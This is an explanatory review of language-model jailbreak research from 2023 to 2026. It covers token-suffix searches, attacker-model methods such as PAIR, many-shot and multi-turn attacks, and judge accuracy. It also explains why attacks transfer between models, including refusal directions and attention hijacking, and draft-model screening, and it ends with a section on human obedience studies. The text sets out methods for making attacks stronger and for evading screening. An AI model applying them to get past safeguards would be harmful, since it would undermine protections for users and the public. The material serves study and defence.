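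They then tested suffixes developed on two or four open models on closed commercial models. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests on which each attempt succeeded.

| Closed model, 2023 | Request alone | One suffix, tuned on four open models | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
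| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column allows four attempts at each request, so it isn't comparable with the one before it. PaLM 2 also had more chances to fail than the other models, because the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Even so, the rates varied widely between models. The attack succeeded most often against GPT-3.5, perhaps because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and hardly ever against Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working, so the rates describe only the models of mid-2023.

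Some of the suffixes were partly readable. Although the search had started from arbitrary tokens, one suffix contained a garbled instruction that roughly told the model to begin by agreeing. This was close to the handwritten trick that Wei and colleagues studied.

### Attacks written by another model

GCG needs a model's weights and a great deal of computation. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method in which a second language model writes the attacks in ordinary sentences. This attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge program checks whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the failed prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again. The attacker model has the whole history of its attempts in its context, but each prompt starts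 a new conversation with the target. The attacker's instructions suggest role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority, all of which people also use on each other.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with up to three rounds in each, so PAIR could make at most 90 attempts at each request. They tested 100 requests on each target. PAIR succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna-13B, 73% with Google's Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% with Llama 2, 3% with an early Claude model and none with Claude 2. A successful attack on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average. An attack on Vicuna cost less than three cents.

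In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 2% of requests to Llama 2, using about 256,000 queries per request. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% on Llama 2 for suffixes tuned separately to each request. The two teams used different requests and judges, which probably explains part of the gap. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that seldom labels harmless answers as harmful but misses many harmful ones, so their figures for both attacks may be too low.

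PAIR also shows the limits of training a model against known jailbreaks. Ten popular handwritten templates had an average success rate of 3% against GPT-4. The comparison favours PAIR, because it had up to 90 attempts and the 3% is an average over templates, but a real attacker can also keep trying. GPT-4 was much less resistant to an attacker that changed its approach after each refusal than to a fixed list of prompts. Later methods made the search more systematic. TAP explores several lines of attack as branches of a tree, and others keep a library of strategies that worked before.

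### Long prompts and long conversations

By 2024, models could read much longer inputs, so attackers could use much longer prompts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes an attack discovered by Anil and colleagues (2024). The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning, so with enough examples the model continues the pattern and answers.

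Anil and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer follows a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling of the examples reduces this quantity by the same proportion. To take invented numbers, if it is 5.0 with 8 examples (a probability of about 0.7%) and each doubling reduces it by a fifth, it is about 1.6 with 256 examples (a probability of about 19%). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduces the power law on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Many-shot jailbreaking is another case of competing objectives, because developers want models to learn from examples and so can't simply remove the ability that the attack uses.

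*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack spread over a conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related topic and then asks for slightly more each time, referring back to what the model has just written. The attacker's messages hardly mention the real goal, and much of the harmful content comes from the model's earlier answers. The paper compares this with the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

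The comparison describes the conversation well, but the model may be responding for a different reason. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. During a Crescendo conversation, the activations stayed in the region typical of harmless requests. When the researchers gave a model only the last message, its activations formed a separate group. They suggest, only as a possibility, that no single message contains enough harmful context to trigger a refusal, and that by the final turn the model still represents its answer as harmless. This explanation does not involve a wish to be consistent, which is one common explanation for the human effect.

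Crescendo depends on the conversation history. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that models with little or no memory of earlier turns resist it better, but a chatbot needs that memory. Several later methods automate the attack, for example by exploring many possible conversations at once and tracking the model's small concessions. *THRD* (2026) concludes from these methods that developers designed safety training mainly for single requests. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, involving long conversations rather than unusual encodings.

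### Judges that counted too many successes

Many early success rates were too high because the judges were lenient, especially those that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about thirty such phrases, from apologies to the word "illegal". This rule counts a paragraph of gibberish as a successful attack and a dangerous answer that warns the activity is illegal as a failed one.

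Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with three human experts on 100 answers, about half of them successful jailbreaks. The table shows the error rates of three judges: the rule-based judge from Zou and colleagues, GPT-4, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The last two columns show what each judge would report for two imaginary attacks if its error rates stayed the same.

| Judge | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed | Reported rate when the true rate is 50% | Reported rate when the true rate is 10% |
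|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 23% | 16% | about 54% | about 29% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% | about 55% | about 24% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% | about 30% | about 12% |

The rule-based judge's errors nearly cancel out for the stronger attack, but for the weaker one it reports almost three times the true rate. A lenient judge therefore overstates weak attacks most and makes them look more like strong ones.

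Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the exaggeration in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. One team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They then had people rate 1,361 answers from several models on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring answers by searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human ratings by an average of 0.48.

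Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model assess whether the answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two values run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful therefore scores close to zero. Souly and colleagues used this judge to test 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests. Only two of the 37 scored above 0.5 on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GCG suffixes still worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not against GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because the developers had trained the newer models against them. The most effective attacks were PAIR and another method in which a language model writes the prompts.

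Even if most published attacks are weak, an attacker who tries all of them can succeed, so these results do not mean that the models were safe. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 attacks for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models they tested.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the most accurate judges divide the decision into smaller questions, as StrongREJECT does. It also recommends testing judges on more than one set of answers, because a judge's accuracy may vary with the kind of attack.

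### Worse answers under attack

Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks often made the answers worse, and they tested this in two settings where the model had no reason to refuse. They applied the 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed its refusal training, and to ordinary exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers.

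It is hard to measure the quality of dangerous instructions, because checking them takes expertise and nobody outside the company can usually compare them with the answers of the same model before refusal training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse something harmless. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as

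(*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

where *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *A*₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR caused a tax of about 91%, which leaves an accuracy of roughly 8%.

Other attacks reduced accuracy much less. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved most of it, although it got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. Adding a system instruction to answer the questions restored the original accuracy, so the losses came from the attacks rather than from training the model to refuse. PAIR, which rewrites the text around a question, caused large losses even when the researchers told the attacker model to leave the question itself unchanged. They found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced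 accuracy.

They also tested the real refusal training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by rewriting arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug deals. Claude refused most of these. PAIR and TAP got answers in more than 99% of cases, and the attacks reduced Claude's accuracy by up to 26% compared with the same problems about unicorns and magic potions.

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a clear trend across five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under nearly all the jailbreaks. Larger losses persisted on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning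 and in a preliminary test of the models as agents. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a jailbroken model will give a bad answer. The trend comes from one company's models and one subject, and the paper calls for tests on others.

### What still works on newer models

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the percentage success rates for seven types of attack on five of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo represents the early models, OpenAI's o1-mini is from 2024, and the other three are from 2025.

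| Type of attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search, a later relative of GCG | 95.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Variations on handwritten templates | 92.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Translation | 68.5 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |
| Codes and ciphers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 80.0 |
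| Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 83.0 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 81.0 |
| Conversation over several turns | 70.0 | 53.0 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 64.5 |

Token search had almost stopped working on three of the four newer models, but it was as effective on Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Handwritten templates failed against Claude and o1-mini but still worked in more than half of attempts against Gemini and Qwen3. Newer models are therefore not automatically more robust, and much seems to depend on how their developers trained them.

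Codes and ciphers worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This fits the prediction by Wei and colleagues that more capable models would be vulnerable to attacks that weaker ones can't understand. The low rate for o1-mini shows that developers can prevent this vulnerability. In the full results, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, had a rate of 68%, so the ability to read codes can't be the only factor.

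The attacks that worked most consistently across models either hid the request inside another task, such as completing a piece of code, or took place over several turns. Both types succeeded at least 25% of the time on every model in the table. Xu and colleagues think multi-turn attacks work because refusal training consists mostly of short exchanges. The 13 attacks did not include many-shot jailbreaking.

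There is less public evidence that distinguishes between types of attack on 2026 models. The safety classifiers that now protect the commercial service stop most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, regardless of how the model itself would respond. The paper also reports that the strongest attackers can get past those safeguards with no meaningful loss in answer quality.

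## Why an attack made for one model works on another: evidence from 2023 to 2026

The suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on open surrogate models in 2023 often worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2. Researchers have since disagreed about how often attacks transfer, partly because they count transfers differently. They have also proposed several explanations of why attacks transfer.

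### Five ways to count the same result

Suppose an attacker prepares 100 attacks for model A, one for each of 100 harmful requests, and sends the same texts to model B. Eighty of them work on A. Twenty-four work on B, and 20 of those also worked on A. Ten of the 100 requests succeed on B without any attack.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate: share of all the attacks that work on B | 24 / 100 | 24% |
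| Conditional rate: share of the attacks that worked on A that also work on B | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Gain over no attack | 24% − 10% | 14 points |
| Joint rate: share of all the attacks that work on both models | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Transfer ratio: success rate on B divided by success rate on A | 24% / 80% | 0.30 |

The raw rate measures how exposed B is to everything the attacker prepared. The conditional rate matters to an attacker who tries everything on A first and sends only what worked. Neither measures how much the attacks contributed, because B would have answered ten of the requests anyway. For example, Zou and colleagues' single suffix had a raw rate of 29% on GPT-4, only about 21 points above the rate without the suffix.

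The conditional rate can also overstate how well success on A predicts success on B. Of the 20 attacks that failed on A, four (20%) worked on B, so testing on A first raises the attacker's success rate on B only from 24% to 25%.

Xu and colleagues report the raw rate and the transfer ratio. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, count an attack as transferred only if it works on both models. For the experiment above, the first team would report 24% transfer and the second 20%, so comparing papers requires first checking how each one calculates transfer.

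### Attacks that carry over

A suffix tuned for one request on one model can also work on other requests and other models. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to tune the suffix on many requests and several models, as Zou and colleagues had done. Huang, Shah and colleagues used GCG, the token search from 2023, to make 50 suffixes on one model, each for a single request, and then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, 34% of the suffixes worked on their own request, but the best one worked on 88% of all the requests. Choosing the best suffix also raised the highest transfer rate to one version of Mistral, a small open model, from 22% to 82%.

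Some of this is luck, because the search involves random choices and picking the best of 50 results takes advantage of the variation. When the researchers repeated the search with ten random seeds, the same request produced suffixes of very different strength. But some requests also reliably produced better suffixes than others.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the strong suffixes disable refusal in general, rather than only forcing a particular opening phrase. They designed a new search objective, IRIS, that favours suffixes that reduce the model's activity along its refusal direction, a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model will refuse. They combined IRIS with GCG and with AutoDAN, a search that starts from a handwritten jailbreak and varies its wording. They made suffixes on Llama 3 8B, chose the one that worked best on a set of 50 requests, and tested it on OpenAI's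 models with 50 new requests. The table gives the percentage of new requests on which each suffix succeeded.

| Target model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 22 | 60 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 56 | 76 |

IRIS improved both searches on every model in the table. The highest rates come from AutoDAN, so they depend heavily on a text that a person wrote. The pure token search reached only 22% on GPT-4o, but most of that is probably due to IRIS, since plain GCG suffixes almost never worked on the same model. AutoDAN with IRIS also worked on 66% of requests to o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

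Xu and colleagues also measured how well their 13 attacks transfer. They prepared each attack on four source models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models) and tested the resulting attacks on three open models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The table shows nine of the attacks.

| Type of attack | Average raw transfer rate | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Token search, a later relative of GCG | 43.4% | 0.46 |
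| Persuasive rewording | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| Conversation over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Translation | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| Request split into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| Variations on handwritten templates | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| Codes and ciphers | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Even the best attack failed more often than it succeeded. The ranking by transfer ratio is different, because an attack that rarely works on either model can still have a high ratio if its success rate on the source is low enough. A ratio above 1 means that the attack worked better on the target than on the source. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source has stronger safety training, so a prompt that fails on it can still succeed on a weaker model. An attacker with access to a well-defended model could therefore use it to prepare attacks on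 models with weaker defenses.

Attacks on agents can transfer too. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then tested a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models and found that they transferred at high rates across models and tasks. Because these attacks had already worked once, the results are closer to a measure of how often successful attacks transfer than of how often any attack does. An agent's robustness had little to do with the size or general ability of its model.

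### Attacks that fail to carry over

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) could not reproduce the broad transfer reported in 2023. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Models fine-tuned only on examples of good answers were much easier to jailbreak than models fine-tuned on people's comparisons of answers, which were very hard to jailbreak even with suffixes optimised directly on them. Vicuna, the surrogate and most vulnerable open target in the 2023 work, was fine-tuned only on examples.

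Huang and colleagues' results help explain the disagreement. Fewer than a tenth of their single-request suffixes were strong and widely effective, so an experimenter who averages over suffixes, or tests only a few, will see little transfer. But an attacker can make many suffixes on an open model and keep the best. Success still varied by target model. Suffixes made with GCG and IRIS on Llama 3 worked on at least 82% of requests to Vicuna and two versions of Mistral, but on only 8% of requests to Llama 2.

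The clearest failures of transfer involve images. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so an attacker can try to optimise an image that makes it answer harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that such images worked on the models used to make them but hardly ever on others. Optimising one image on eight models at once did not help. Rando and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion that year. The result was surprising because altered images transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

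### Refusal as a direction

A model's activations at any point can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They averaged a model's activations over many requests of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

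*r* = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

This difference, *r*, is the refusal direction. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added *r* to the activations, the model refused harmless ones. They found this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Changing the activations changed the behaviour, which shows that the direction helps cause refusal.

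If many models refuse in this way, a text that moves one model's activations away from its refusal direction might do the same in another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines three properties that might predict when this happens. Let *a* be the activations at the end of a request and *a*′ the activations after adding a suffix.

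- Refusal connectivity is *a* · *r*, which measures how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is *a* · *r* − *a*′ · *r*, which measures how far the suffix reduces that activation.
- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change from *a* to *a*′ at right angles to *r*.

With only two dimensions and *r* = (1, 0), a suffix might move a request from (5, 2) to (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is then 5, the suffix push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

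Ball and colleagues made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Suffix push was the only property that consistently predicted success. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2, where the effect was weakest, and by about 35 on Llama 2. When all three properties were analysed together, requests with high refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Orthogonal shift was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tested on explained at most 5% of the variation.

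Most of this concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues also studied transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, in both directions. Among suffixes made on Llama and tried on Qwen, those with more push again tended to succeed more often. Too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama for the analysis to show anything significant.

These results are correlations, and the team's interventions had small effects. Changing GCG to favour suffixes with more push on Llama 3.2 raised the number of successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 at the best of six settings, but two of the settings did worse than ordinary GCG. Rewording requests to weaken their refusal connectivity made them only slightly easier to jailbreak.

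IRIS is a stronger test of the same idea. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary GCG suffixes worked on 2% of requests. Adding the penalty on the refusal direction raised this to about 50%, and also replacing the usual agreeing phrase with a better target answer raised it to 58%. The gains on OpenAI's models came from changing the objective on Llama alone, so suppressing the refusal direction in one model makes a suffix more likely to work on others.

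### Suffixes that capture attention

The refusal direction describes where a successful suffix moves the activations, but not how a string of nonsense moves them. In a standard language model, attention is the only mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, every token receives weighted contributions from the tokens before it. The last tokens before the answer are usually markers from the chat template, and the model computes its first word from the information these markers have received.

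In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested whether suffixes take over this step. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the final markers in 1,000 jailbreaks that had worked, nearly all of them failed. Blocking the suffix's other connections, such as those leading directly to the answer, mattered only occasionally. They then took attacks that had failed and replaced the attention output at the final markers with the output from a successful attack on the same request, which made most of them succeed.

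Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last marker. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared in many layers. Suffixes that captured more attention tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer.

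To test whether attention capture causes this breadth, the researchers changed the search to favour suffixes that draw more attention. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35% to 39% on a small Qwen model. As a defence, they reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their size. This lowered the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and reduced scores on ordinary tests by about two points or less.

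Interventions therefore support this account well, but only as an explanation of why a suffix works on many requests to one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test whether suffixes that capture more attention also transfer better between models. Attention capture may cause suffix push, because a harmful request that contributes little to the final markers would activate the refusal direction less, but they leave that connection to future work.

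### Models that represent text alike

Models may share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways, an explanation that covers other attacks as well as suffixes. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested it in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model and scored them with StrongREJECT. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score over the ten answers.

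To measure how alike two models are, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model and compared the two lists. If the lists shared 50 neighbours for every prompt, they would contain 150 different neighbours between them, and the models' similarity would be 50 out of 150, or one third. Because the prompts were harmless, refusal did not affect the measure.

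Angell and colleagues then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. It always predicted well for the pairs of models with the most similar representations. For less similar pairs, the predictions varied in quality, and some of these pairs also shared many weaknesses. Similar representations therefore seem to be enough for transfer but not necessary.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, so it might increase with model size. But only six of the models were that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six were successive versions of Llama 70B. Closely related models share training data and methods as well as representations, so this correlation can't show which of these causes the transfer.

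The team therefore made models more alike on purpose. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added examples of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The imitator's representations became more like those of the model it copied, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better. This held for existing jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the imitator. Papernot and colleagues had used the same strategy on digit classifiers in 2016.

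The experiment shows that imitation increases transfer. It gives weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, since imitation may also change a model's style or its general resistance to jailbreaks. It also shows that an operator can't prevent this kind of preparation by blocking harmful requests, because the attacker needs only ordinary answers from the target.

Fine-tuned versions of one model are an extreme case of similarity. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the original model's internal representations can be used to predict which jailbreaks will work on a fine-tuned version the researchers had not used before. The accuracy was around 75% or higher for models derived from Llama 2 7B. A company that adapts an open model should therefore expect attackers to develop jailbreaks on the original.

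### Inputs and internal representations

The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer seems to contradict an explanation based on shared weaknesses. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations usually don't unless the two models arrange those representations in the same way. Similarly, a street address leads to the same house on two maps of a town, but "three centimetres up from the station" leads to different places if one map has north at the top and the other has east.

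Gupta and colleagues express this mathematically. One network turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second uses the representation *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and the weights *Qᵀw*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to *x* affects both outputs equally. But adding *δ* to each network's internal representation changes the first output by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · (*Qδ*).

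If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of the best attack's effect on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The researchers acknowledge that real models differ in more complicated ways than a rotation, so the calculation illustrates the idea but does not predict actual transfer rates.

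They first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels transferred well between them, but changes to the internal layers mostly failed on networks other than the original, with some exceptions in the first layer. For language models, they optimised "soft prompts", sequences of internal vectors that need not correspond to real tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model rarely affected independently developed ones, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama model, saved during fine-tuning, whose representations were almost identical.

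Gupta and colleagues then optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0 to 100%. They argue that images behave differently because each model's adapter has its own way of converting a picture into the vectors that go straight into the language model. When they bypassed the adapter and optimised those vectors directly against the language model, the attacks transferred.

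This last experiment is good evidence that the adapters block transfer. But the distinction between inputs and representations is less clear than the name suggests, because a picture is also an input, and the researchers count it as a change to the representation only after seeing how the model processes it. In all these cases, transfer depends on whether two models process the altered material in the same way, which is close to Angell and colleagues' account. The failures to transfer may not last. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that carry over to newer models, although its method also learns from the target models' responses and so isn't pure transfer.

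### From small open models to frontier ones

Only the companies that run closed models can measure those models' refusal directions or trace their attention, so the public evidence about mechanisms comes from open models, many of them small. Ball and colleagues used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly on one with 2 billion. Arditi and colleagues used models with up to about 70 billion, as did Angell and colleagues.

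IRIS provides the best evidence linking these models to larger ones. Targeting the refusal direction of an 8-billion-parameter model raised the success of GCG suffixes on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%, which suggests that refusal works in at least partly related ways in the two models. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o has a single refusal direction, because a suffix could work on two models for different reasons.

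Results for one attack are also a poor guide to results for others. Token search never succeeded on o1-mini in Xu and colleagues' tests, but Huang and colleagues' best AutoDAN suffix worked on 54% of requests to the same model. Huang and colleagues also noticed that some of their prompts were rejected before they reached o1, probably by an input filter. All these closed models date from 2025 or earlier.

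Gupta and colleagues mention a hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If this is right, attacks should transfer more easily between the largest models, perhaps including image attacks. Differences in safety training could make transfer harder, as Llama 2's resistance suggests.

### Small models as an early warning

Operators can also use transfer to defend a model. If a jailbreak written for a large model also affects a small one, an operator can test each prompt on the small model first. Cai and colleagues built a screening system on this principle. A small "draft" model, with about 130 million parameters, writes 20 answers to each incoming prompt. These drafts don't need to be good, because the user never sees them. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 checks each one, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% are flagged (at least four of the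 20). Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model.

The system can raise an alarm even when a jailbreak transfers unreliably, because harmless prompts almost never led the draft models to write anything unsafe. Prompts that GCG had produced for large models often led to at least a few unsafe drafts.

Cai and colleagues compared the system with two ordinary uses of the same classifier. Reading only the prompt is fast but misses many attacks. Compared with this method, the drafts reduced the miss rate by an average of 57% for GCG attacks but only 8% for AutoDAN attacks. Reading the large model's finished answer gives the classifier more information, but the operator has to generate the whole answer first. This took up to 334 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 0.4 to 1.4 seconds for the drafts. The drafts' miss rate was also 17% lower on average than with finished answers,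 although it was higher for some combinations of attack and model. All three methods correctly classified about 98% of harmless prompts, but these were ordinary questions about subjects such as writing and reasoning, so they don't show how often the system would block a legitimate question about a subject such as poisons.

A draft model can produce unsafe text even when the attack hasn't transferred to it. OPT-125M, one of the two draft models, was trained only to predict text, not to refuse, so it may respond unsafely to a harmful request without any jailbreak. Unsafe drafts are still useful for screening, but measuring how much the jailbreak contributes would require sending the same harmful requests without it.

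Attackers could also look for prompts that affect the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Codes and ciphers may be an easier way around the system, since a model with 130 million parameters probably can't decode a message that a frontier model reads easily. The researchers tested GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, none of which relies on a code.

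## How people are talked into fraud: research from the 1960s to 2026

Fraudsters reuse a few approaches on thousands of people, much as an attack that works on one language model can often be reused on another. In the 1960s, psychologists began testing why people comply with strangers. Later researchers measured how often employees click on fake emails, and some now run experiments in which a language model tries to persuade people.

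### Obeying a stranger

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men for what he told them was a memory experiment at Yale University. An experimenter asked each man to act as a teacher and give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to move up one switch after each mistake. The learner, an accomplice in another room, received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped responding after 315. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four increasingly firm phrases.

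All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them (65%) went to 450. Milgram had asked students to predict the result, and they expected at most 3% to go that far. In later versions of the experiment, which he described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the rate depended heavily on the situation.

| Version of the experiment | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
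| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by phone | about 21% |
| Another apparent volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers, both accomplices, refuse to continue | 10% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, some of the men who took orders by phone said they were raising the voltage when they weren't. But people can obey a voice on the phone in a workplace where they are used to following instructions. In a hospital experiment by Hofling and colleagues (1966), an unknown "doctor" phoned 22 nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one prepared to give it before a researcher stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 prepared to give it.

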